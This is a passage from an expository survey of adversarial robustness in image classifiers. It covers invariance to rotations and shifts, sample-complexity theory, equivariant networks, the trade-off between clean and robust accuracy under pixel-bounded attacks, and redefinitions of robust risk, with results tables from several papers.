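Wang, Zhu and colleagues illustrate the possible outcomes by rotating handwritten digits 180 degrees. Invariance is correct for a 0, which remains a 0, but incorrect for a 6, which becomes a 9. A 4 becomes a shape that nobody writes as a digit, which they call the extrinsic case. Only the 6 and the 9 contribute to the unavoidable loss of accuracy. If each made up 10% of all digits, and every upside-down 6 were identical to a 9 that occurs equally often, the loss would be 10 percentage points.

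### When robust training should cost nothing

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml found no loss of clean accuracy in their SVHN experiments, and they also give a theoretical reason to expect this. They assign each image a transformation set, which contains rotated and shifted versions of it. The attacker may replace the image with any member of its set.

Their first theorem has two premises: the transformation sets do not overlap, and the available functions include every function that is constant on each set. It states that every function with the lowest possible loss under attack is then constant on each set. To see why, let $A$ contain all the outputs that a network gives on one transformation set, and let $L(a, y)$ be the loss of output $a$ when the correct label is $y$. The attacker can choose the worst output for each label, so the average loss on this set is

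$$\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_{a \in A} L(a, y)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{a \in A} \mathbb{E}_y[L(a, y)] \;\ge\; \min_a \mathbb{E}_y[L(a, y)].$$

The right-hand side is the average loss of the best single output. Giving this output everywhere in the set never increases the loss under attack, and it reduces the loss if there is only one best output. For cross-entropy loss, there is only one best set of label probabilities.

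The second theorem adds the assumption that, once we know which transformation set an image belongs to, its exact rotation and position give no further information about its label. The best output is then the same for every image in the set, so the best function under attack also has the lowest possible ordinary loss. If every version in each set also occurs in the data and the loss satisfies a technical condition, every function with the lowest ordinary loss gives the same output for every image in a set. Ordinary training with unlimited data and perfect optimisation would then produce a robust classifier without searching for attacks.

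**Disjoint sets.** A set of transformations is a group if it contains the reverse of each transformation and the combined result of any two. All rotations form a group, but rotations of up to 30 degrees do not, because two turns of 20 degrees make one of 40. Yang and colleagues start from the full group of rotations and shifts, which divides all images into equivalence classes. From each class they take one subset, the versions that occur in the data, so the subsets cannot overlap. One subset might contain a house number at every tilt from -15 to 15 degrees. They also assume that each pixel image comes from exactly one continuous image, since a computer can rotate a grid of pixels only by estimating values between them. They say this assumption typically holds in practice, but they also say they use interpolation because the correspondence is generally not one-to-one.

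The experiments use a different attack, which searches 30 degrees in both directions because an image's position in its subset can't be determined from the image. It can turn an image already tilted by 15 degrees to 45 degrees, outside the subset, so the loss that training minimises is an upper bound on the loss in the theorem. This attack is roughly symmetric, apart from interpolation and the corners that rotation cuts off, but it is not transitive, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Defending against it still need not reduce clean accuracy if no two images with different labels conflict. For example, an upright 6 and an upright 9 are half a turn apart, so turning each by 30 degrees does not make them look the same.

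The premise of **independent labels** is stricter than clean accuracy requires. In the example with $u$ and $v$, if $v$ is malicious in 70% of cases, the label depends on the input, but there is no unavoidable drop in clean accuracy because "malicious" is the most likely label for both. The dependence does affect the predicted probabilities. The lowest possible cross-entropy loss is 0.439 if a classifier can give $u$ and $v$ different probabilities of being malicious, and 0.471 if it must give both 0.82. The premise seems reasonable for small tilts of house numbers, because the digit stays the same.

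The argument assumes a function class rich enough to include every function that is constant on each set. A network with a fixed number of layers cannot represent all of these functions, and training may not find the best one the network can represent. Either limitation can make robust training reduce clean accuracy even when the unavoidable loss is zero.

### Rotated house numbers and photographs

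Yang and colleagues tested the theory on SVHN and CIFAR-10 with ResNet-32, a 32-layer image network. The attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels in each direction. Only three numbers describe such an attack, so a computer can search a fine grid of them. Five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles give 775 versions of each image. Using a grid of 7,500 versions instead lowered the measured accuracy by less than 2.5 percentage points on these datasets. Gradient-based search works much worse for these attacks than for pixel changes. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 89.9% of images correctly under a gradient-based attack but only 69.7% under the grid search.

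A full grid search would be too slow during training, so the "worst of 10" method draws ten random transformations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. Some versions also penalise differences between the network's outputs for the original and transformed images. They measure the difference with either squared distance or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The table shows averages over five training runs.

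| Training | SVHN clean | SVHN grid | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.48% | 18.85% | 92.11% | 9.52% |
| Standard with random rotations | 93.97% | 82.60% | 89.93% | 58.29% |
| Worst of 10 | 96.03% | 90.35% | 91.76% | 71.17% |
| Worst of 10 and untouched images | 96.56% | 88.83% | 93.44% | 68.14% |
| Worst of 10, KL penalty | 96.13% | 92.71% | 90.41% | 77.47% |
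| Worst of 10, squared penalty | 96.53% | 92.55% | 90.53% | 77.06% |

All the defences in a column face the same attack on the same data, so the unavoidable loss of clean accuracy is the same for each. On SVHN, random rotations lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points, while the squared penalty raised it by one point and gave much higher accuracy under attack. The loss with random rotations must therefore come from training. These differences are much larger than the standard errors, which are at most 0.15 points for the clean SVHN figures. Yang and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by grid accuracy on the test images, so the penalised methods' grid figures may be slightly too high.

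On CIFAR-10, both penalties lowered clean accuracy by more than one and a half points, while training on untouched images as well as the worst of ten raised it by 1.3 points. On CIFAR-100, the same method raised clean accuracy from 70.2% to 73.0% and grid accuracy from 5.1% to 35.9%. Its grid accuracy was somewhat lower than that of the penalties, so there is a trade-off for these networks. However, this trade-off is hard to attribute to the attack relation, because tilting a photograph of a horse by 30 degrees does not turn it into a photograph of a cat.

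Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how much the orientation of their images varies. The house numbers in SVHN are often photographed at an angle, so rotated training images resemble ordinary test images and help the network classify them. Most CIFAR-10 photographs are upright, so the network has to learn to recognise tilted objects that rarely occur in the test set. This explanation fits the premise that every version in a transformation set really occurs, but the theorem alone cannot explain the gain on SVHN. With unlimited data, the best ordinary classifier would be just as accurate as the best robust one, so the gain comes from better use of limited data.

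### Training on images that are always moved

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) had already introduced worst-of-10 training and compared it with random rotations and shifts on three datasets. The largest was ImageNet, which contains photographs of a thousand kinds of objects. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by grid accuracy.

| Dataset | Standard training | Random transformations | Worst of 10 |
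|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% / 26.0% | 99.5% / 95.8% | 99.5% / 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% / 2.8% | 90.0% / 58.9% | 91.3% / 69.2% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% / 31.4% | 66.0% / 32.9% | 76.1% / 52.8% |

On ImageNet, random transformations lowered clean accuracy by ten points and hardly improved grid accuracy. Worst-of-10 training raised grid accuracy by more than 21 points without lowering clean accuracy, but took about six times as long. For comparison, adversarial training against small pixel changes lowered the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy to 80.2%.

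On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the networks trained on random transformations were more accurate on randomly moved images than on untouched ones (68.6% against 66.0% on ImageNet). These networks hardly ever saw an untouched image during training, and moved images look different because black pixels fill the empty space at the edges. In another experiment, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border to every image, including the untouched ones. Random transformations then lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.4 points instead of 2.6. The unfamiliar look of untouched images thus seems to account for most of the loss on CIFAR-10, which also fits the gain that Yang and colleagues obtained by adding untouched images to training. On ImageNet, however, the loss was still nine points with the border, so there must be another reason.

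Engstrom and colleagues also tried voting, in which the network classifies several randomly moved copies of an image and the most frequent label becomes its prediction. For the CIFAR-10 network trained on the worst of ten, voting raised clean accuracy from 91.3% to 93.4%, above the 92.6% of standard training. It also raised that network's grid accuracy from 69.2% to 77.3%. On ImageNet, voting raised grid accuracy by almost four points but lowered clean accuracy by about one.

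### How many examples invariance saves

Knowing that all inputs in an equivalence class have the same label should make learning easier, because one labelled example reveals the labels of the entire class. Shao, Montasser and Blum calculate how much easier in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (2022). They start from the VC dimension, a measure of the richness of a set $H$ of classifiers. It is the largest number of inputs to which the classifiers in $H$ can give every possible combination of two labels. When the VC dimension is larger, a learner may need more examples to find the right classifier.

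Two further measures apply to problems with a group of transformations. The VC dimension across orbits, $\text{VC}_{ao}$, counts only inputs from different equivalence classes, or orbits. The VC dimension of orbits, $\text{VC}_o$, also requires the classifiers to be constant on each of these inputs' orbits. Suppose there are $k$ upright images, each with $n$ rotated versions, including the original, and the classifiers in $H$ can label all $nk$ images in any way. The ordinary VC dimension is $nk$, while both new measures equal $k$.

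The table shows how the number of examples needed for an error of at most $\eta$ grows, leaving out logarithmic factors and the dependence on how certain the learner must be. These rates apply when some classifier in $H$ correctly labels both the natural inputs and all their transformed versions. The first row gives the worst case over possible groups of transformations.

| Learner | Number of examples grows with |
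|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the transformations | $\text{VC}(H)/\eta$ |
| Trains on all transformed copies | $\text{VC}_{ao}/\eta$ |
| Best possible | $\text{VC}_o/\eta$ |

Training on transformed copies can fall short of the best possible result because it uses only the equivalence classes of the training examples, while the best learner also uses the equivalence class of each new input. In one example, the inputs are the numbers from 1 to $2d$ and their negatives, and the attacker can flip the sign. Every classifier in $H$ answers 1 for exactly $d$ of the positive numbers and 0 for all other inputs. Negative numbers always get the answer 0, so a number and its negative can have the same answer only if both get 0. The best learner therefore needs no examples. Training on transformed copies may need a number of examples proportional to $d$, because it has to pick a classifier from $H$,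 and each of these answers 1 for $d$ numbers.

Training on transformed inputs can do harm if no classifier in $H$ is correct on them. In an example from Shao and colleagues, land birds are photographed in front of land and water birds in front of water, and every classifier in $H$ uses only the background. One of these classifiers is right on every natural photograph, and ordinary training finds it quickly. If we add copies with the backgrounds swapped, each kind of bird appears in front of both backgrounds, and no classifier in $H$ fits the data. A learner that cannot distinguish originals from copies may then need arbitrarily many more examples than ordinary training. The unavoidable loss of accuracy is still zero, because a classifier that used the bird would be right on every photograph. $H$ contains no such classifier, so it does not meet Yang and colleagues' premise of a rich enough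 function class.

### Building invariance into the network

Designers can build invariance to a transformation into a network instead of training for it, for instance by averaging the network's outputs over all transformed versions of an input. Normalisation also makes the network invariant, by replacing each input with one fixed representative of its equivalence class. Both methods make the classifier robust everywhere against the chosen transformations, but they reduce clean accuracy if the equivalence classes contain inputs with different most likely labels. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) notes that real data often follow a symmetry only approximately, for example because of biased measurements, and that strict constraints can then worsen predictions.

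In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tested correct and incorrect symmetry constraints on a task of classifying points in a ring by whether they fall in one of $n$ evenly spaced "petals" or in the gaps between them. Rotating a point by $360/n$ degrees never changes its label. A network that averaged its outputs over these rotations needed fewer examples than an unconstrained one. When the rotations were 0.7 times the correct angle, the network did worse than the unconstrained one, although it averaged over just as many copies. In theory, the correct constraint reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of $n$. Adly's estimate was compatible with this, but the more cautious of two confidence intervals also included no reduction. A network trained on rotated copies did exactly as well as the network with the correct constraint if it also averaged its outputs over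 the rotations at test time. Adly calls the study exploratory, and its task is artificial.

*Benefit of Structured Representations* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2026) compared several versions of ConvNeXt, a modern image network, on nine datasets of natural images. It used only quarter turns, which form a group and rearrange the pixels of a square image without interpolation. One version was invariant and another was equivariant. In an equivariant network, turning the image rearranges its internal values predictably, so the final layer can still give different answers for different orientations.

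| Network, trained from scratch | Mean accuracy compared with the plain network |
|---|---|
| Equivariant | +10.3 points |
| Invariant | +5.3 points |
| Plain, trained on randomly turned images | -7.7 points |

The invariant network was more accurate than the plain one on eight of the nine datasets, but eight points less accurate on SUN397, a collection of photographs of places. On SUN397, the equivariant network was five points more accurate than the invariant one with the same number of adjustable values, so discarding information about orientation did reduce accuracy. Under the cost formula, this loss is avoidable for most such images. A photograph of an aircraft still shows the same aircraft when turned on its side, and an ideal invariant classifier could work out which way up the scene belongs. This seems difficult for the networks to learn.

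The results are relevant to Yang and colleagues' explanation of the SVHN gain. Hölzl and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a classifier could tell original images from rotated ones and the size of the equivariant network's advantage. The advantage was 27.9 points for aircraft, which have the most consistent orientation, and only about two points for PCam, a set of tissue images without any natural orientation. The effect of training on randomly rotated images is closer to what Yang and colleagues would predict. This training lowered accuracy by 13 points for aircraft but by about one point or less for PCam, photographs of food and photographs of materials. These last three datasets are also among the larger ones, so their size may explain the small losses instead.

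The amount of training data matters. The equivariant network's advantage over the plain one shrank by almost ten points for every tenfold increase in training images, and on that trend, it would disappear at about 267,000 images. After pre-training on ImageNet, the plain network was 2.8 points more accurate. More data can also favour the equivariant model. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) found that, when predicting properties of molecules, an equivariant model's error fell faster with more data than that of a model trained on rotated copies, although the model trained on rotated copies was sometimes better when data was scarce.

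## Attacks limited in size

The relation between images whose pixels differ by at most $\epsilon$ is symmetric but not transitive, so it does not divide images into equivalence classes that could each get a single answer. A classifier that is robust to such an attack everywhere is useless, as in the example of the row of ten inputs.

To see why, let the inputs be all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and let $f$ be robust everywhere against changes of at most $\epsilon$. Take any two images $x$ and $x'$ and fade the first into the second in $n$ equal steps:

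$$x_i = x + \frac{i}{n}(x' - x), \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, n.$$

Suppose a classifier $f$ never changes its answer when an image changes by at most $\epsilon$. Any image $x$ can be turned into any other image $x'$ in $n$ equal steps, each of size $\|x' - x\|/n$, which is at most $\epsilon$ if $n$ is large enough. The answer stays the same at every step, so $f(x) = f(x')$, and $f$ gives all images the same answer. The usual l-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, so 32 steps are enough to turn any image into any other.

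The proof holds for any connected space, meaning one that doesn't split into separate pieces, because a chain of small steps joins any two inputs. If the inputs instead form clusters more than $\epsilon$ apart, and the images between the clusters don't matter, a classifier can give each cluster its own answer and keep that answer under attack.

### The fragile band

A classifier that gives at least two different answers on a connected space must have inputs at which a small change, of size at most $\epsilon$, flips the answer. These inputs form a band extending $\epsilon$ to either side of the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues define the boundary error as the share of all inputs that lie in this band and are classified correctly before an attack.

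Defenders accept the band and try to put it where few inputs occur. This is the idea behind TRADES, the training method by Zhang and colleagues. For two classes, let $Y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, let $f$ be a score whose sign is the answer, and let $\phi$ be a loss that falls as its argument grows. TRADES then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)Y\big) + \max_{\|X' - X\| \le \epsilon} \phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

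The first term is large when the answer is wrong. The second is large when an attack within the size limit can change the sign of the score, whether or not the original answer was correct. A smaller $\lambda$ gives more weight to the second term.

The band costs no accuracy if it lies in empty space. Two well-known constructions show how a distribution can leave no such space.

### Stripes as narrow as the attack

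In the example by Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. Their labels alternate in stripes of width $\epsilon$, which is also the farthest the attacker can move a number. To derive the unavoidable accuracy loss of 1/2, we can assume that the number of stripes is even and pair each number $x$ in the first stripe with $x + \epsilon$ in the second, each number in the third with its counterpart in the fourth, and so on. The two numbers in each pair have different labels, and the attacker can turn either into the other.

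A classifier that protects $x$ must give the partner of $x$ the same label as $x$, which is wrong for the partner. It can therefore protect at most one number from each pair, so robust accuracy is at most 1/2. A classifier that reaches 1/2 must protect one number from almost every pair and mislabel the other, so its clean accuracy is also 1/2, compared with 1 for the Bayes classifier.

If the stripes are at least $4\epsilon$ wide, the correct labelling leaves only the numbers within $\epsilon$ of a border unprotected, a total length of $2\epsilon$ per border. No classifier can do better, because none can protect both a number up to $2\epsilon$ to the left of a border and the number $2\epsilon$ to its right. The stripes are wide enough that these pairs do not overlap between borders, so every classifier loses at least $2\epsilon$ per border. The correct labelling therefore has the highest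 possible robust accuracy, and achieving it requires no loss of clean accuracy.

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, for example, the highest possible robust accuracy on a hundred stripes of width 0.01 is 0.5, and reaching it lowers clean accuracy by 0.5. On twenty stripes of width 0.05, the highest is 0.62, with no loss of clean accuracy. The example proves that a loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable, but only for labels that alternate throughout the input space at about the scale of the attack.

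### One strong feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) construct a case that looks more like a realistic learning problem. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature $x_1$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ further features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

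With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses only the first feature, which is right 95% of the time if $p = 0.95$.

Now let the attacker change every feature by up to $\epsilon = 2\eta$, which is 0.06 here. Subtracting $2\eta y$ from each weak feature moves its mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The weak features then have exactly the distribution that they would have in the other class, while the first feature is as informative as before. Four situations can arise:

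| | First feature right (probability $p$) | First feature wrong (probability $1-p$) |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched input | Both kinds of feature indicate the correct label | Only the weak features indicate the correct label |
| After the attack | Only the first feature indicates the correct label | Neither indicates the correct label |

A classifier sees only whether the two kinds of feature agree. Let $u$ be the probability that it contradicts both when they agree, and $v$ the probability that it follows the first feature when they disagree, each averaged over the two labels. Then

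$$\text{clean error} = pu + (1-p)v, \qquad \text{accuracy after the attack} = pv + (1-p)u.$$

Since $p \ge 1/2$, we have $1-p \le p^2/(1-p)$, and therefore

$$pv + (1-p)u \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big[(1-p)v + pu\big] \;=\; \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{clean error}.$$

Robust accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy under this one attack, so it has the same upper bound. With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% clean accuracy at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is 95%, and a classifier that uses only the first feature reaches it, provided $\epsilon$ is below 1 so that the attacker cannot reverse that feature's sign.

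No classifier has a robust accuracy above $p$. Robust accuracy is at most the accuracy $A$ after this attack and at most the clean accuracy $C$, so it is at most any weighted average of the two. One such average is

$$(1-p)A + pC = p - (2p-1)u \le p.$$

Robust accuracy can equal $p$ only if $A$ and $C$ both do. The best robust classifier therefore has a clean accuracy of exactly 95%, so the unavoidable drop in clean accuracy is just under 5 points. The much larger drop from 99% to 19% applies to a classifier that keeps its clean accuracy instead of giving up the minimum needed for the best robust accuracy.

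The argument assumes that the budget is at least $2\eta$, so that the attacker can make the weak features look like the other class, and that $p$ is below 1. When $p$ is below 1, an input whose first feature is right can have its weak features shifted by $2\eta$, and the result could also be an untouched input from the other class whose first feature is wrong. The two inputs conflict, and the attacker can turn either into the other. If the first feature were always right, the classes would be 2 apart in that feature, and an attacker with a budget below 1 could not make them meet.

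Ordinary training does not find the robust solution. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a support vector machine, a standard linear method, trained on unlimited data reaches over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% accuracy under attack when $\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p \le 0.975$. Training the same method on the worst-case inputs gives an accuracy of $p$ both on clean inputs and under attack.

Tsipras and colleagues checked whether real data resemble their model by training linear classifiers to distinguish the digits 5 and 7 in MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels that correlate only weakly with the label, whereas the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding more weakly correlated pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.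 The mechanism thus exists in real images, at least for linear classifiers. A nonlinear classifier may not need the weak features if it finds strong ones that no linear combination of pixels captures.

### Distances between real images

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argue that the classes in real image datasets are too far apart for either construction to apply. They measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. One of their datasets, Restricted ImageNet, groups ImageNet animal photographs into broad classes such as dogs, cats and frogs. The last column of the table gives half the smaller of the two distances, which is the budget at which the first conflict would appear.

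| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set | Budget at first conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

The figures for SVHN leave out three of its 73,257 training images, which were either duplicates with different labels or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet also contained three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. SVHN has the smallest margin, with its first conflict at 1.5 times the usual budget.

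The paper also constructs a robust classifier for separated classes. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and the classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest input. If the attacker moves an input by less than $r$, it is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other. The label stays correct, so clean and robust accuracy are both 1. The distances change gradually as the input moves, so the underlying scores can be smooth. Computing these distances requires knowing every input that can occur in each class, but a training set contains only some of them.

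Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification. They point out that the model by Tsipras and colleagues violates separation, because its first feature is sometimes wrong and normal distributions are unbounded. However, their test could not detect this violation. In a sample of 10,000 points from that model with $d = 10{,}000$, the closest pair with different labels would typically be more than 4 apart, because in so many dimensions two random points nearly always differ greatly in at least one feature. Attacks limited to 0.06 can create conflicts only between points at most 0.12 apart, so the sample would pass the separation test by a factor of more than thirty, although the unavoidable loss of accuracy is almost 5 percentage points.

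The authors acknowledge that they measured only a sample, but argue that close pairs must be rare if none appear between the training and test sets. In the example with weak features, close pairs are too rare to find, yet almost every input has possible neighbours from the other class. The measurements rule out a cost on the images in the dataset, but not a cost from many weak features.

The choice of labels also affects whether similar images conflict. Restricted ImageNet merges 118 ImageNet classes of dogs into one, which prevents the conflicts that can arise in the full dataset when two nearly identical photographs are labelled as different breeds. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes groups of duplicates in which every copy has a different label, probably because the dataset's creators removed duplicates only within classes. *OCCAM* (2024), whose method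 of choosing between classifiers relies on separation, found only 8 such cases among 40,000 images from ImageNet, 4 among 40,000 from the smaller Tiny ImageNet, 3 among 20,000 from CIFAR-100 and none in CIFAR-10. Counts from part of a dataset miss duplicates whose other copy is outside that part.

Exact duplicates add nothing to the cost of robustness, though, because every classifier gets one of the two labels wrong even without an attacker.

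### Redefining robustness

The usual definition of robust accuracy requires a classifier to give the original label $y$ to every point in the reachable set. In the stripes example, a number that moves into the next stripe should keep its old label, even though a number that started there should get the other one. Several authors think this requirement is a mistake. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) suspect that a definition is wrong if it makes accuracy and robustness incompatible, because people recognise images accurately and small pixel changes rarely mislead them.

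They introduce a reference classifier $g$, such as human vision. A change from $x$ to $z$ counts as a successful attack on $f$ only if

$$f(x) = g(x), \qquad g(z) = g(x), \qquad f(z) \neq g(x).$$

If $f$ is already wrong at $x$, the mistake counts as an ordinary error. If an attack changes the value of $g$, the value of $f$ may change too. The definition in effect removes every pair $(x, z)$ with $g(x) \neq g(z)$ from the attack relation. Attacks can then never turn two inputs with different values of $g$ into the same input, so the two no longer conflict.

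Suggala and colleagues prove that if $g$ is a Bayes classifier, every classifier that minimises a weighted sum of ordinary error and this new adversarial error is also a Bayes classifier. This is because $g$ has the lowest possible ordinary error and, by definition, no attack on $g$ can succeed. If $g$ is not a Bayes classifier, the trade-off returns, because the Bayes classifier minimises one part of the sum and $g$ minimises the other.

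They also show that the new definition is unnecessary if some Bayes classifier never changes its answer within $\epsilon$ of an input that occurs, because the old definition then gives no trade-off either. In their demonstration, inputs fill two squares separated by a gap of 2, and the most likely label in each square is right 70% of the time. Linear classifiers trained against l-infinity attacks kept the lowest possible error of 30% for $\epsilon$ up to 1. Above 1, the attacker can move points from the two squares to the same place, and the error could rise.

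Even without a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, ordinary training may fail to produce a robust model. If some coordinates are always zero in the data, their weights don't affect clean accuracy, and gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values. An attacker can exploit these weights by changing those coordinates. Suggala and colleagues construct a case in which ordinary training makes no clean errors but an attacker succeeds on at least 95% of inputs, even under the new definition.

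Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, object to a different part of the usual training goal. Suppose a blurred image shows a cat with probability 0.9, and a slightly altered version shows a cat with probability 0.6. "Cat" is the better answer for both. Yet robust training asks the model to output 0.9 for the altered version when the attack starts from the first image, and 0.6 for the first image when it starts from the second. A model that outputs the true probabilities therefore doesn't count as optimally robust. With $p_d$ for the true probabilities and $p_\theta$ for the model's, the two training goals are

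$$\text{usual: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{z \in N(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|z)\big)\Big], \qquad \text{SCORE: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{z \in N(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(\cdot|z)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|z)\big)\Big].$$

SCORE (self-consistent robust error) compares the model's predictions with the true probabilities at the altered input, so the true probabilities are the best solution for both clean and altered inputs.

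The table applies the three definitions to the Bayes classifier in the stripes example, using only the most likely labels for SCORE.

| Definition | Failure at an altered input | Error of the Bayes classifier | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Answer differs from the original label | 100% | Labels of the original inputs |
| Suggala and colleagues | Answer differs from the reference classifier's, which has not changed | 0% | The reference classifier's answer to every altered input |
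| SCORE | Answer differs from the most likely label there | 0% | The most likely label of every altered input |

Both new definitions require labels for altered inputs, including ones that never occur naturally. These labels are seldom available, so in practice Pang and colleagues go back to the original ones. If a true distance $D$ replaces the KL divergence, SCORE differs from the usual loss by at most a constant,

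$$C = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{z \in N(x)} D\big(p_d(\cdot|x),\, p_d(\cdot|z)\big)\Big],$$

which measures how much the true probabilities vary within the budget. Reducing the usual loss therefore reduces an upper bound on SCORE. If the usual loss falls below $C$, however, the model has become smoother than the truth. In an artificial example, SCORE began to rise at that point while the usual loss kept falling.

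For testing, Pang and colleagues assume that the most likely label never changes within the budget, which makes their measure identical to ordinary robust accuracy. Their proposal therefore changes how models learn probabilities but doesn't resolve conflicts between labels. Replacing the KL divergence with a squared error improved clean accuracy in several of their image experiments with little or no loss of robustness, which suggests that part of the measured drop in clean accuracy came from how the models were trained. They acknowledge that a trade-off remains when data are limited.

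Under the new definitions, a detector can also miss some attacks without being counted as wrong. In the earlier example with four files, the attacker disguises the malicious file $a$ as the harmless file $c$. The correct answer for an untouched $c$ is "harmless", so under either new definition the detector is correct to let the disguised file through, even though the file is still malicious. These definitions suit images, where an image altered to show something else deserves a new label, but not security problems in which the attacker hides what an object is without changing it.

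### Changes that alter the true label

High robust accuracy can be a defect if some changes within the budget alter an image's true label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study altered images that people assign to a new class but the classifier still assigns to the old one. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but overly robust networks still classify it as a 3.

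The problem arises because distance between pixels is a poor measure of meaning. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph is an l2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A budget large enough to include such noise therefore also requires the model to answer "goldfinch" for the picture of a pineapple. A better distance would solve this, but finding a perfect one is as hard as classifying the images. Under a perfect distance, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any of another class, so choosing the label of the nearest known image would always be right.

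To generate such images automatically, Tramèr and colleagues took an MNIST test image, searched for the closest training image of a different class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the test image to look more like it within the budget. They made 100 images this way for each type of attack. One author also altered 50 test images by hand. Forty evaluators then each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a label other than the original.

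| Alteration | Share of images with a new label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A small number of pixels, by any amount (automatic) | 55% |
| All pixels by up to 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| All pixels by up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| All pixels by up to 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| All pixels by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

All the evaluators gave the same answer for 98 of 100 unmodified digit images, and over 90% of them agreed on the other two.

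Tramèr and colleagues then tested networks on the successfully altered images. At a limit of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the human labels on 33% of them, and a network trained against changes of up to 0.3 agreed on none. On the images with a few changed pixels, the undefended network agreed on 80% and a defended one on 56%. The number of images is small, but every defended network did worse than the undefended one in every comparison. Training against larger changes lowered agreement further, and a network trained against changes of up to 0.2 did worse than the undefended one even on images with changes of 0.3 or more, which were beyond its training limit.

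Even a correct proof of robustness can guarantee a label that is no longer right for the altered image. One network was proven to give at least 87% of MNIST test images their correct test label under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the evaluators on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12%.

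These results also qualify the distances measured by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues. In MNIST, the first conflict appears at a budget of about 0.37, yet people already see a different digit in a fifth to a quarter of the images altered by up to 0.3. The dataset contains only centred and straightened digits, so the closest recognisable digit of another class is often missing from it. Clean accuracy on the test set does not reveal the damage either, because the network's mistakes appear only on digits that the dataset leaves out. Within the dataset, the network can use features that happen to work there, such as the number of bright pixels, which predicts the digit 8 fairly well in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4.

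The two redefinitions treat such a network differently. For Suggala and colleagues, a change that alters the reference classifier's answer is not an attack, so a network that misses the change has no adversarial error. SCORE compares the network's answer with the true label of the altered image, so it counts the mistake unless one assumes that labels never change within the budget. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), a comparison of definitions, also favours counting an altered input as a failure whenever the classifier's answer there is wrong, including when the classifier has ignored a real change. A fully correct classifier then has no adversarial error.

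Tramèr and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training, which discourages networks from relying on features that work only for centred digits. The resulting networks' labels matched people's more often, but networks trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended network.

For colour photographs, the usual limits on attack size are probably small enough to avoid most such cases. Tramèr and colleagues cite experiments in which changes of 25/255, about three times the usual limit of 8/255, reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images. But on ImageNet, a suitable pattern of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is one of the dataset's thousand classes.

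## How much accuracy image classifiers lose in practice

The classes in the standard image datasets are far enough apart that a classifier could in principle label every picture correctly, even under the usual attacks. Real networks still lose clean accuracy when trained to resist them, and the size of the loss depends heavily on what we compare these networks with.

### The leading networks

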